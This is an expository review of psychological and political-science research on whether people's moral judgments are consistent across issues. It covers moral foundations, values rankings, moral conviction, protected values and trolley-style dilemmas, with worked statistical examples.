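Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) argue in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* that abstract survey questions exaggerate how differently people judge, because respondents may have different situations in mind. When asked how relevant authority is to right and wrong, one person may imagine a rude child and another a soldier who disobeys an order. Blumenau and Lauderdale wanted to compare people's judgments of the same concrete acts.

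Blumenau and Lauderdale used 74 short descriptions of everyday wrongs, each of which violates one foundation. Nearly 4,000 people in Britain and the United States each saw six random pairs and chose which act was more wrong, or answered that the two were about the same. In one pair, one man lies about how many days he has taken off work and another punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. From these answers, Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated how wrong each group of people considers each act, using a model much like the one for the kidney choices. In a second experiment, another 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the MFQ.

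The correlations below show how closely the groups' rankings matched.

| Groups compared | Concrete wrongs, UK | Concrete wrongs, US | MFQ items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Trump and Biden voters agreed at 0.95, and people who voted for and against leaving the European Union agreed at 0.98. Conservatives gave somewhat more weight to loyalty and somewhat less to care than liberals did, as the theory predicts. But both groups considered the violations of care much worse, on average, than the violations of loyalty. Ideological differences in the weight given to each foundation explained very little of the variation in judgments.

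The figures for the MFQ items are imprecise because the questionnaire has only 30 items. The true value behind the 0.37 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.68. The British figure for the two extremes is also uncertain, because fewer than 5% of respondents chose either end of the scale.

Part of the contrast arises because people consider some of the 74 acts far worse than others, while they rate the MFQ items much closer together in importance. Suppose each group's score for an item is the sum of a part that both groups share and an independent part of its own with a variance of 1. If the shared part has a variance of 10, the two groups' scores correlate at 10/11, or 0.91. If it has a variance of only 0.6, they correlate at 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, even though the groups disagree by the same amount. This can't be the whole explanation, because Blumenau and Lauderdale also found smaller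 political differences on the concrete acts for every foundation except loyalty.

These correlations also differ from the others in this discussion because they show whether two groups rank acts in the same order, not whether individuals who are strict about one act are strict about another. A correlation of 0.91 helps a stranger guess which of two acts Ruth considers worse, but only in the way that near-unanimous agreement made the kidney pair easy to guess. Averaging over a group also hides differences among its members. Each person judged only six pairs, too few to say much about any one person's pattern.

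Knowing that someone is conservative barely improves our guess about how they will judge everyday wrongs like these. The experiment therefore undermines the popular idea that we can infer from a person's conservatism which foundations they rely on, and then use those foundations to predict their judgments in any domain.

Blumenau and Lauderdale chose acts with no overt political content, so their result doesn't mean that people on the left and right agree about abortion. People who agree that harm is wrong can still disagree about who is at risk of harm. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes research in which both sides share a morality based on preventing harm but make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Two people could have identical care scores but opposite views on logging if only one of them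 sees a forest as easily hurt.

### The same values in a different order

If people apply one set of moral weights to every issue, each foundation should play a similar role across issues. Teas, Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *Values in Context*, tested a version of this in five studies with 3,327 participants. They asked participants how relevant they found each foundation, and how much they saw their position on each of four issues as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. According to moral foundations theory, care and fairness should lead liberals to see an issue as moral, while loyalty, authority and purity should do so for conservatives. Teas and colleagues found political differences, but these varied from issue to issue and didn't always fit the theory.

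They conclude that the foundations may be better at predicting which side people take than whether people see the issue as moral. A stranger usually wants to know which side Ruth takes, so this limitation often won't matter. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to use her foundation score to predict where she will refuse to compromise.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz had people rank a list of values as general guiding principles in their lives, and then rank them again with a particular issue in mind, such as abortion or the environment. The order changed, and people's positions on an issue were more closely related to their ranking for that issue than to their general ranking. Seligman and Katz concluded that people rank their values to suit the issue rather than having one fixed value system.

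A ranking of values that changes between domains would be evidence against Schwartz's theory, but people who rank freedom first "for abortion" may only mean that freedom is more relevant there, which the theory allows. They may also choose their position on abortion first and then rank the value that supports it higher. In either case, a general ranking of someone's values is a poor substitute for knowing which values they would apply to a new issue.

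How stable people's values appear also depends on how researchers ask about them. Ciuk (2011), in *Value System Stability in the Mass Public*, ran a survey experiment that gave participants slightly different information before they judged the importance of several values. Some participants rated each value separately, and others ranked the values against one another. The information shifted the ratings more than the rankings. When the order did change, two values traded places while the others stayed roughly where they were.

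Ciuk also compared national surveys from 1994, 2003 and 2005. Americans' average ranking of values changed temporarily after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He suspects that the attacks made certain values come to mind more easily without changing people's deeper commitments. The surveys didn't follow the same individuals over time, so we can't tell whose ranking changed.

If someone's values mostly keep their order, with only one or two pairs close enough to swap, we can predict their views on issues where their top values all favor the same side. Prediction is harder when the closely ranked values conflict. If Ruth ranks security and equality almost level, a news story about rising crime may be enough to change her answer about a policy that sets one against the other, and we couldn't have predicted the change from her earlier ranking.

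### Whether politics shapes the concerns

In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tested whether political opinions influence moral concerns, rather than the other way around, as this report has assumed so far. They used surveys that had measured people's moral foundations and political attitudes more than once. The participants included over a thousand people in an American election panel, more than 400 Australians and several hundred Americans from an online work platform, according to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape person's morals*.

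Hatemi and colleagues found little sign that people's earlier moral foundation scores help predict how their politics later change, though they should if foundations shape politics. Earlier ideology predicted later foundations two or three times better than earlier foundations predicted later ideology, and political attitudes were more stable over time than foundations were. Perhaps people pick a political side and then learn to describe their morality in its terms.

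Measurement noise can produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical population where nobody's morals or politics ever change and the two correlate at 0.6, suppose a survey measures ideology perfectly but measures foundations with a reliability of only 0.5. When researchers use both earlier scores to predict people's later ideology, the foundation score adds nothing. When they use both to predict later foundation scores, the earlier foundation score predicts poorly, so ideology improves the prediction and gets a standardized weight of about 0.26. Ideology appears to drive morality, although neither drives the other. An analysis can correct for this, but only with a good estimate of how noisy each measure is.

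Haidt made a related complaint about an earlier study by Smith, Hatemi and three others, which concluded that foundations are too unstable to explain ideology. On the website of his book The Righteous Mind, he pointed out that they had improvised a very short measure for the first wave and used a better one for the second. He thought the first measure was so poor that their data couldn't be used to draw any conclusions about stability. That objection doesn't refute the 2019 paper, which used other data, but low reliability has been a problem for the MFQ in general.

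Experiments avoid the problem of timing. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (Voelkel and Brandt, 2018) reports two experiments with 958 people that varied the group the moral questions were about. Liberals and conservatives both endorsed the moral foundations more strongly when they belonged to or liked the group. So the same person can appear to care a lot or only a little about loyalty or fairness depending on who would benefit, and people have to imagine a group when a questionnaire doesn't mention one.

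On a few issues, though, moral opinions seem to be strong enough to change people's party loyalty. Goren (2024), in *Stronger Issues, Weaker Predispositions*, argues that most people's opinions on most issues are unstable and have little effect on anything else, but that their views on abortion and gay rights are exceptions. Goren and Chapp, in *Moral Power*, argue that people adjust both their party ties and their religious commitments to fit their views on these two issues. For example, a Democrat who firmly opposes abortion may drift away from the party rather than change their mind.

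The direction of influence can differ between people and between issues. A person may choose a party because of abortion and then adopt its view of carbon taxes, which they had never thought about. Their views on the two issues would then correlate with those of other partisans, even though the moral concern that led them to the party had nothing to do with carbon.

### From one policy opinion to the next

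In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when Americans took a left-wing position on one policy issue, this usually didn't predict whether they were left-wing or right-wing on another (as summarized by Malka, 2019). He concluded that little in most people's psychology pushes them consistently to one side.

Malka writes that political scientists have generally accepted this conclusion. Americans who follow politics do line up on the left or the right, more so than they did a few decades ago. But most researchers think they do this by adopting the positions of politicians, who bundle unrelated positions together to attract a broad coalition. On this view, someone who knows a voter's position on gun control can guess their position on abortion because a party put the two on the same platform.

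The main objection to Converse is that a single survey question measures opinion poorly. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued in 2008 that much of the apparent incoherence in people's opinions is measurement error. When they averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad area, such as the role of government in the economy, opinions looked well structured and stable. With enough questions, opinions were almost as stable as party identification, which is one of the most stable things political surveys measure.

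To see how averaging does this, suppose that answers to any two questions about the economy correlate at 0.25, and so do answers to any two questions about sexual morality. Suppose also that an answer from one area correlates at only 0.10 with an answer from the other. If a researcher averages ten questions in each area, the two averages will correlate at

0.10 / [(1 + 9 × 0.25) / 10] = 0.10 / 0.325 ≈ 0.31

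The chance of correctly guessing which side of the median a person falls on rises from 53% to 60% only because the researcher has asked more questions.

Averaging can also remove settled opinions along with the noise. Someone may generally favor low taxes and little regulation but have a firm, lasting belief that the state should own the railways. If a researcher averages that answer with nine others, it almost disappears, just as a careless answer would. The average then summarizes the person's economic views well, even though it is a poor guide to what they think about railways. For a stranger who has to guess Ruth's answer to one question about one wood, it matters a great deal whether averaging has removed random error or a settled opinion.

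In 2018, Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan used surveys that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions more than once, and divided the variation in their answers into three parts. On average across a set of prominent political issues, a single left-right dimension accounted for about one seventh of the variation. People's stable but idiosyncratic views on particular issues accounted for about three sevenths, and changes in their answers from one survey to the next accounted for the other three sevenths.

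These shares suggest that opinions on two issues would correlate at about 1/7, or 0.14, if ideology were the only thing the issues shared and each drew on it to the average extent. People's answers to the same question on two occasions would correlate at about 4/7, or 0.57, because both ideology and idiosyncratic views persist.

| What the stranger knows | Correlation with the answer | Correct side of the median |
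|---|---|---|
| The person's answer on a different issue | 0.14 | 55% |
| The person's answer on a different issue, if neither answer contained any noise | 0.25 | 58% |
| The person's earlier answer on the same issue | 0.57 | 69% |

Ansolabehere and his colleagues were right that noise hides a good deal of structure, but even after it is removed, ideology doesn't explain most of a person's settled opinion on an issue. People's idiosyncratic views on particular issues (the person-by-issue component) account for three times as much of the variation as their place on the left-right scale (the person component).

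These are averages, and some people and issues are more predictable. When Lauderdale and colleagues used two ideological dimensions instead of one, the share of variation explained by ideology doubled. Ideology also explained almost twice as much of the variation among people who knew a lot about politics as among people who knew little.

A second dimension doesn't necessarily help predict preferences across domains, though. *The Divergent Foundations of Social and Economic Political Ideology* (Costello, 2022) found that conservatism on cultural and moral issues has different psychological roots from conservatism on markets and redistribution, and that traits associated with more of one are often associated with less of the other. If the two dimensions are mainly social and economic, then someone's view on euthanasia helps predict their view on same-sex marriage much more than their view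 on wages.

### Moral concern or party loyalty

Party loyalty seems to explain better than moral concerns why opinions on unrelated policies go together. The pattern is much weaker among people who pay no attention to politics than among people who do, though both groups have concerns about harm and purity. If moral concerns were the main explanation, the two groups should show the same pattern.

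Even the link between a moral concern and an opinion on a single issue can depend on political knowledge. Milesi (2016), in *Moral foundations and political attitudes*, studied four policy positions that earlier researchers had found to be closely related to purity. Concern for purity predicted opinions on euthanasia and on equal rights for same-sex and unmarried couples, but only among people who understood politics well. Perhaps these people have worked out what their concerns imply. At least as likely, they have heard politicians and commentators connect purity with these policies, and have learned which moral language goes with which side.

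Moral concerns still help predict political views. Koleva and colleagues found that the foundations predicted opinions even among people with the same ideology. The 19 moral measures explained about a quarter of the variation in political orientation even when strong partisans were excluded. Moral concerns matter most on a few issues about sex, birth and death, where many people hold firm views that their party can't easily change. Researchers on moral foundations have studied these issues most, so their results probably overstate how well moral concerns predict opinions in general.

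Much of the consistency in people's answers to political surveys comes from following their party, but no party has a well-known position on whether the next kidney should go to the person who has waited longest. A prediction of Ruth's answer to that question therefore has to rest on her general concerns, which are weak predictors, or on her settled views about that kind of case, which a stranger can learn only by asking her about similar cases.

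## Surveys of which issues a person treats as moral or sacred

A stranger might find it easier to guess how firmly Ruth holds her views than what those views are. If she rejects every exception to the kidney queue, perhaps she rejects exceptions to any rule. Some psychologists look for such people by asking them whether their position on an issue is a moral one. Others ask what they would refuse to trade, however great the benefit.

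### Letting people decide what is moral

The psychologist Linda Skitka lets the people she surveys decide which issues are moral, whereas researchers who use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire decide in advance which concerns count. She measures moral conviction, a person's sense that their position on an issue rests on fundamental right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual questions. One asks how far someone's feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", and another asks how far they are "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". People answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

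A strong opinion needn't be a moral conviction. In the political science dissertation *No Compromise*, Ryan (2014) points out that someone can loathe Brussels sprouts without minding that other people eat them, but someone who would never clean a bathroom with the American flag would probably be angry at anyone who did. Skitka and colleagues report that across 21 issues, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with the belief that one's position is objectively true, and at 0.44 with the belief that it applies everywhere.

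It is also hard for other people to change these views. In 2006 the US Supreme Court let the states decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide. People's judgments of how fair the ruling was depended more on the strength of their moral conviction about the issue than on how legitimate they had considered the court beforehand. If Ruth's view of the kidney queue is a moral conviction, we can expect her to keep it even if a committee disapproves, but that doesn't tell us whether she has a similar conviction about woods.

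People differ in whether they see a given political issue as moral, even when the issue is economic. Political scientists used to assume that abortion and same-sex marriage were moral issues and that the economy wasn't, so Ryan asked 217 students and 472 Americans recruited online about five issues: same-sex marriage, stem cell research, the war in Afghanistan, Social Security, and the right of unions to bargain with employers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average moral conviction was 0.75 for same-sex marriage and 0.33 for union bargaining. But on every issue, at least a fifth of people scored above 0.7, and a similar share put themselves at the very bottom.

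In a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans, education was the most moralized of ten issues, and health care scored higher than abortion. The budget deficit came last, but its average was only 0.17 below education's. Scores on any single issue varied far more from person to person than the averages varied from issue to issue.

### Whether some people moralize everything

Ryan compares moralizing to physical fitness. Some people are fitter than others overall, but a person can also have strong arms and weak legs. He measured each person's overall tendency to moralize by averaging their moral conviction across the issues they had rated.

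He reports how well those ratings hang together as Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of ratings (k) and the average correlation between them (r). If the ratings have similar spreads, we can work backwards from alpha to the correlation:

r = α / [k − (k − 1) × α]

Alpha was 0.65 among the students, who rated five issues, so the average correlation between two issues was 0.65 / (5 − 4 × 0.65), or about 0.27. Among the people recruited online, alpha was 0.68 and the average correlation was about 0.30. In the national survey, alpha was 0.70 with only three ratings, so the average correlation was 0.44. By the same-side formula, if we know whether someone moralizes one issue more than the median person does, we can correctly guess whether they also do so for another issue 59 to 64% of the time.

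The national figure is the least comparable of the three. Each person rated the issue they thought most important, the one they thought least important and a third that the researchers picked at random, so different people rated different issues. They also answered the same single question about each issue, so anyone who habitually picks the high end of a scale would appear to moralize everything.

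Still, people who moralized many issues combined more warmth toward their own presidential candidate with more dislike of the opponent, even after Ryan controlled for how strongly they identified with a party. This suggests that the average measures more than a habit of ticking boxes. The tendency to moralize many issues was almost unrelated to age, sex or political knowledge, and church attendance explained less than 3% of it. It was highest among strong partisans on both sides. Some of them may moralize politics in particular, which would tell us little about how they view a waiting list for kidneys.

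In their review, Skitka and colleagues excluded studies that average moral conviction across issues because they think averaging causes confusion about what the researchers have measured. That is a good reason for caution if the aim is to understand someone's view of a particular issue. If Ruth moralizes medicine intensely and forests not at all, her average describes neither view. But the average may be the best evidence available to someone who knows nothing else about her view of forests.

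### Dividing up moral relevance

In their surveys on data-gathering technologies, Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured the general tendency and the issue-specific pattern in the same people. They surveyed 376 Americans in their first study and 621 in their second. They also kept the answers of 589 people of 50 nationalities, whom they recruited by mistake when they opened the second survey without restricting it to the United States.

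Each participant read short, neutral descriptions of six technologies. One, about criminal investigations, described a small plane that photographs a city every second, so that after a crime the police can zoom in on the scene at an earlier moment. The others included technologies for healthcare, hiring, and government scoring of citizens. After each description, participants answered two moral conviction questions on a seven-point scale. Asking two questions let the researchers separate some of the noise in the answers from the effect of pairing a particular person with a particular domain.

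| Share of the variation | First US sample | Second US sample | International sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 34% | 29% | 24% | 29% |
| Pairing of person and domain | 41% | 50% | 56% | 49% |
| Between domains | 6% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Unexplained remainder | 19% | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Implied correlation between domains | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| The same, if the remainder is pure noise | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

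As before, the implied correlation is the person part divided by everything except the domain part, which gives 29/94, or 0.31. If the remainder is only noise, removing it gives 29/78, or 0.37. Someone who knows how strongly a person moralizes the hospital technology could correctly guess whether that person is above or below the median on the hiring technology about 60% of the time, or 62% if the noise could be removed.

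Some of the largest share, the 49%, may be passing error rather than evidence that each person has their own settled view of what is moral. People answered the two nearly identical questions together, so if someone misread the description of the hospital technology, or had just seen a news story about leaked medical records, both answers would shift in the same direction. The analysis would then count the shift as part of that person's view of healthcare.

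To find out how much of the 49% is stable, researchers would have to ask the same people again later, which Kodapanakkal and colleagues didn't do. If all 49 points are stable, and so are the 29 points between people, a single question would have a retest correlation of 78/94, or 0.83. The table assumes that the 29 points are entirely stable, so a lower correlation would mean that some of the 49 points are temporary.

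| Retest correlation | Stable part of the 49 points | Correlation between domains without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 49 | 0.37 |
| 0.66 | 33 | 0.47 |
| 0.57 | 25 | 0.54 |

0.57 is roughly what American surveys find for opinions on political issues. If moral relevance is no more stable than that, half of the apparent variation specific to a person and a domain is noise. The stable half would still be almost as large as the differences in people's general tendency to moralize. A retest would therefore probably still show that people differ in which technologies they moralize, but it might not show that these differences are larger than those in the general tendency.

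The person part may also contain error. Suppose 10 of its 29 points come from the way people use a seven-point scale. Removing them leaves 19/84, or a correlation of 0.23.

It is also not certain what the general tendency is. When Kodapanakkal and colleagues considered all their predictors together, none of the five broad personality traits they measured helped explain who moralized the technologies most. Sensitivity to injustice did, in both samples of the second study, and so did seeing the technologies as risky. The researchers conclude that people aren't simply more or less moralizing in general. A person who scores high on all six technologies may care about surveillance and biased algorithms but have no moral feelings about forests. The correlation between moralizing kidneys and moralizing forests could therefore be well below 0.31.

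Even a perfect correlation between moral relevance scores wouldn't show which side anyone takes. Someone who supports flying the surveillance plane over the city because it catches murderers and someone who opposes it because it watches everybody can both give it the highest score. Kodapanakkal and colleagues asked separately whether people supported each technology.

### Values that people refuse to trade

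Questions about protected values do show which side of an issue a person takes. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca defined these as values that people refuse to trade for other goods, especially money. For example, someone with a protected value for old forests would not give up any old forest for any amount of money.

Baron and Spranca thought protected values come from rules about actions ("do not destroy forests") rather than from concern about results. They therefore expected people with such values to feel responsible for their own part in a wrong even when that part makes no difference to the outcome. In one of their tests, a person can buy the last share on special offer in a company that does something they object to. Another buyer will take the share if they don't, and the sale won't affect the share price. People with a protected value tended to say that buying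 it would still be wrong. Baron and Spranca also expected them to care less about how much damage is done, to deny that a trade-off is necessary, and to get angry when the value is violated.

Lim and Baron tested these ideas in 1996 with 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States. They presented 20 actions, five in each of four categories. The rights category included discrimination and low wages, and the environment category included logging and toxic waste. The "preference for nature" category included abortion, gene therapy and organ sales, and the personal category included putting parents in a home against their will. For each action, students could say that they didn't oppose it, that it was acceptable only if its benefits were great enough, or that it "should not be allowed under any circumstances". The last answer counted as a protected value.

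Students gave that answer 54.5% of the time. In 84% of those cases, they also said it would be wrong to own any investment in a company or government that did such a thing, compared with 51% of cases in which they were merely opposed. People with protected values were also less likely than the merely opposed to say that the action would be worse if twice as many people did it (36% against 50%), so their insensitivity to numbers can't come just from strong opposition.

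Three of the actions come close to the questions about Ruth.

| Action | Malaysia | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting people sell their organs | 30% | 58% | 41% |
| Logging untouched old-growth forests | 67% | 51% | 57% |
| Paying the lowest possible wages and benefits | 54% | 74% | 75% |

The figures are the shares of students who would never allow each action. No country's students had significantly more protected values than the others overall, but students in different countries protected different things. Many of the differences matched government policy. For example, Singapore had banned art it considered offensive, and only 9% of the Singaporeans would never allow such a ban, compared with 37% of the Americans.

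Individuals also differed in how many values they protected. Nine students protected nothing on the list, and three protected everything they answered about. Alpha across the 20 actions was 0.82. With that many actions, this implies an average correlation of only 0.19 between them, so the high alpha is not strong evidence for a general tendency.

Because these are yes-or-no answers split fairly evenly, a correlation of 0.19 means that predicting one answer from another would be right about 60% of the time. If all the correlations were 0.19, the number of protected values a student had among 19 actions would correlate at 0.39 with their answer about the twentieth, which would raise the accuracy to about 66%. Adding more actions could never raise the correlation above the square root of 0.19, or about 0.43.

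Lim and Baron also looked for the four categories in the students' answers. If people hold the environment sacred as a whole, refusing to allow logging should correlate more strongly with refusing to allow the destruction of coral reefs than with refusing to allow low wages. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer alike, and it didn't recover the categories. A sample of about 230 students is small for finding weak groupings among yes-or-no answers, so this is only mild evidence that the groupings don't exist. It does suggest that we can't conclude a person holds the whole environment sacred just because they refuse to allow the logging of an old forest.

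### Conflicts between protected values

In an experiment from a later paper, *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000), 52 people imagined being president of the United States and considered cuts to ten programs, including cancer surgery for the poor, famine relief, laws against sweatshops and the protection of old forests. Six people treated all ten programs as protected, and four treated none as protected. If each person's ten answers had been independent of one another, we would expect about 0.2 people, rather than the ten observed, to fall into these two groups.

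The answers therefore reflected some consistent attitude. Because every question was about cutting government programs, it may have been an attitude to such cuts rather than a general refusal to make trade-offs.

The same people then chose between two programs. When both programs were protected, they gave one of them priority 53% of the time, nearly as often as when neither was (57%). In two thirds of the conflicts between protected values, they didn't think it would be immoral to sacrifice either one. They said "choices like this can always be avoided" in 23% of all such conflicts, compared with 12% of the other cases.

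The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, from tragic trade-offs, in which both values are sacred. In 2000, Tetlock and four colleagues had participants judge another person who faced one kind of choice or the other. Participants thought well of someone who found a taboo trade-off easy and badly of someone who found it difficult. For tragic trade-offs, these judgments were reversed.

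Ryan recounts that participants in this research also condemned people who merely tolerated others' willingness to make such trades. Some participants wanted to do something morally cleansing after only imagining the trades.

These distinctions make Ruth's answers less puzzling. If a rich patient offered to pay to jump the queue, she would face a taboo trade-off and would probably refuse at once. Choosing between an older patient and a younger one pits life against life, so holding life sacred doesn't tell her whom to choose. The town's plan for the wood trades nature for money that will keep people warm. Ruth might refuse to give up the same wood for a car park. To predict whether she will compromise a sacred value, we need to know what she would be trading it for.

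### How far absolute refusals give way

People who say that no benefit could justify an act can sometimes think of exceptions when asked. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 situations and asked whether any benefit could be great enough to make each one acceptable. No benefit could justify removing dying patients' organs without their consent, according to 64% of the students. For cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, 58% said the same, as did 80% for exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. Baron and Leshner then asked the students to think of exceptions. Among those who had refused absolutely, 59% could think of one for the organs, 69% for the forest and 46% for the steelworkers. Students often kept their original answer even after thinking of an exception, and across all the situations only about a tenth of the absolute refusals changed.

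The number of refusals also depends on which answers are available. In the interviews, where students could say only "never" or "if the benefits are great enough", 57% of answers were "never". Another group answered a similar list online with ten options, including one for rules that allow occasional exceptions. They said they couldn't imagine any acceptable case in only 38% of their answers. The groups differed in other ways, so the options may not explain the whole drop. Still, some people may choose "never" on many issues in a two-option survey because they take the word less literally than others do, rather than because they hold absolute values.

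In another experiment, with 63 people, Baron and Leshner asked some participants to find exceptions for only half of the issues they had answered about. Protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on those issues but barely changed on the others, going from 46% to 47%.

This is some of the best evidence that protected values attach to particular issues, because it comes from an experiment and not just a correlation. It isn't decisive, because a general habit of not looking for exceptions could still explain all of a person's absolute answers. Baron and Leshner suggest that people don't look for exceptions unless asked.

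People also refuse less often when the risk of harm is small. In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms ranging from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. A protected value here means the person had said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then.

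| Chance of the harm | Approval, no protected value | Approval, protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If people put an infinite value on avoiding the harm, the right-hand column would be all zeros. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held".

The pattern in the table is also surprisingly regular. In every row, the odds of approval are between six and ten times lower when people have a protected value. We can represent this by adding a fixed penalty, τ, to the kind of formula that Keswani and colleagues used for kidney choices:

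ln [ P(accept) / P(refuse) ] = Σ β_F × (advantage on feature F) − τ

The penalty applies only if the person regards the trade as taboo. Suppose a kidney patient has a 60% chance of being chosen on the medical and social facts, which makes the sum 0.4. The patient then offers the hospital money. A penalty of 2 lowers the sum to −1.6 and the chance to 17%, though a large enough advantage could still outweigh the penalty. Applying the same penalty to the middle column of the wheat table gives 44, 26, 12 and 6%, close to the right-hand column.

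The fit is worse when the benefit is uncertain, because people with protected values then reject the riskier options almost every time. People also expressed protected values more often about extinctions than about stomach aches, so part of the penalty may reflect the more serious harm.

Even so, a finite penalty describes these choices much better than an infinite weight does. Researchers could therefore compare domains more precisely by estimating each person's penalty separately for medicine, forests and wages, instead of counting how often someone says "never". They could then check whether people with large penalties in one domain also have large ones in the others.

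### A general tendency or particular issues

All of these surveys found that people who treat one thing as moral or sacred are somewhat more likely to treat another that way, which supports the idea of a general tendency. The average correlations lie between about 0.2 and 0.4, higher than the 0.14 or so that a shared position on the left-right scale would produce between two policy opinions. The link also appears between things that no party has told people to connect.

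But all of these correlations come from people who answered the same question about one issue after another in a single sitting, so habits of answering probably account for some of the agreement. The issues were also often closely related, such as six uses of data or ten government programs. Lim and Baron's list covers the widest range of subjects and gives the lowest correlation. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found more variation in how particular people responded to particular domains than in people's general levels, and Teas and colleagues found that the concerns associated with moral conviction change from issue to issue. People probably have a weak general tendency to treat issues as moral or sacred, but most of what makes something sacred to a person is specific to that thing.

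The general tendency is of little help in predicting a student's answer to a particular question. Among Lim and Baron's American students, 57% would never allow the logging of untouched forests. Suppose that this answer correlates with the one about organ sales at the average of 0.19. Then about 68% of the students who would never allow organ sales would also never allow the logging, compared with 49% of the other students, a difference of 19 percentage points. Malaysian and Singaporean students differed by 28 points on organ sales, so knowing a student's country would help more in predicting that answer than knowing their answer about forests.

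## Experiments that give the same person many moral dilemmas

People look far more predictable when researchers repeatedly give them the same kind of moral choice rather than choices about different subjects. Researchers usually use sacrificial dilemmas, in which the choice is whether to harm one person to save several. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. Psychologists often call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian judgment, though they disagree about whether the name fits.

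### Keeping one's rank while the average moves

The strongest evidence for consistency comes from experiments that the psychologist Erik Helzer and colleagues published in 2017. They first asked 122 adults whether the sacrifice was appropriate in five dilemmas, and asked them again at least eight days later. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66.

In two further groups, of 130 and 327 adults, each person made 32 judgments about dilemmas set in eight contexts. Earlier researchers had found that these contexts made people more or less willing to accept a sacrifice. Even so, people who were more willing than others in one context tended to be more willing in the rest. This consistency was almost perfect once Helzer and his colleagues combined each person's judgments.

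The average could differ between contexts even if everyone kept the same rank. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Jan would accept one, three and five sacrifices out of ten when they have to kill by hand, and four, six and eight when they only have to flip a switch. The average doubles, but the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Predicting Omar's score in the second context would require knowing both his score in the first and how much scores change on average between the two.

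Combining the answers also accounts for much of the consistency, as it did with political opinions. If any two single judgments correlate at only 0.30, the average of 16 judgments will correlate at 0.87 with the average of 16 others. People's overall scores can therefore be almost perfectly consistent even when their individual answers are quite unpredictable.

*Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) shows how much the details of a dilemma can change people's answers. Bartels gave 71 students 14 dilemmas, each in one of three versions. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a crying baby will give them all away unless someone smothers it. The standard version put six people at risk. The vivid version added a description of the baby struggling to breathe, and the catastrophe version raised the number at risk to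 20. On a scale from 0 (would not do it) to 1 (would do it), the average answer was 0.37 for vivid versions, 0.45 for standard versions and 0.54 for catastrophe versions.

Bartels had also asked the students how much they agreed with rules such as "One should never psychologically or physically harm another person". Average willingness to make the sacrifice varied from story to story, but students who agreed more with the rules were less willing to make it, with a correlation of −0.32 across all the dilemmas.

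That correlation is small, though. Someone who knew a person's score on one measure could guess whether their score on the other was above or below the median 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Sensitivity to Moral Principles* (Bostyn and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier studies also found only small links between people's stated principles and their choices in dilemmas, and explains that people often decide differently from how they describe themselves.

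### How often people reverse a judgment

Helzer's figure of 0.66 is for averages, but Paul Rehren and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong looked at single answers in a study published in 2022. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to rate on a seven-point scale whether a character in each of six dilemmas should sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognize. The retest correlations for the six dilemmas ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, with an average of 0.66.

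The match with Helzer's result is partly a coincidence. His number measures the stability of the average of five yes-or-no answers, while 0.66 measures the stability of individual ratings on a finer scale. The average of all six ratings should be more stable than that.

Forty-nine percent of the ratings changed, typically by two points. In 14% of cases, people crossed the midpoint, switching between thinking the character should do it and thinking the character shouldn't. These reversals were substantial, averaging 3.6 points on the scale. If a researcher used one dilemma to sort people into utilitarians and their opponents, about one person in seven would land in the opposite group a week later. This rate is close to the reversal rate for repeated kidney pairs on which people disagree.

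People can keep their rank about equally well on two dilemmas even if they reverse their judgments much more often on one of them. Rehren's (2020) master's thesis at Duke University, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reports figures for the 241 of these people who also completed a third round. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others, and only 6% of people reversed their judgment between the first two rounds. In another, a hostage could save the rest of his group by cutting one companion's throat, and 17% reversed. But the retest correlations were almost the same, at 0.66 and 0.64. The surgeon's plan is probably so unpopular that people can change their ratings quite a lot and still disapprove of it.

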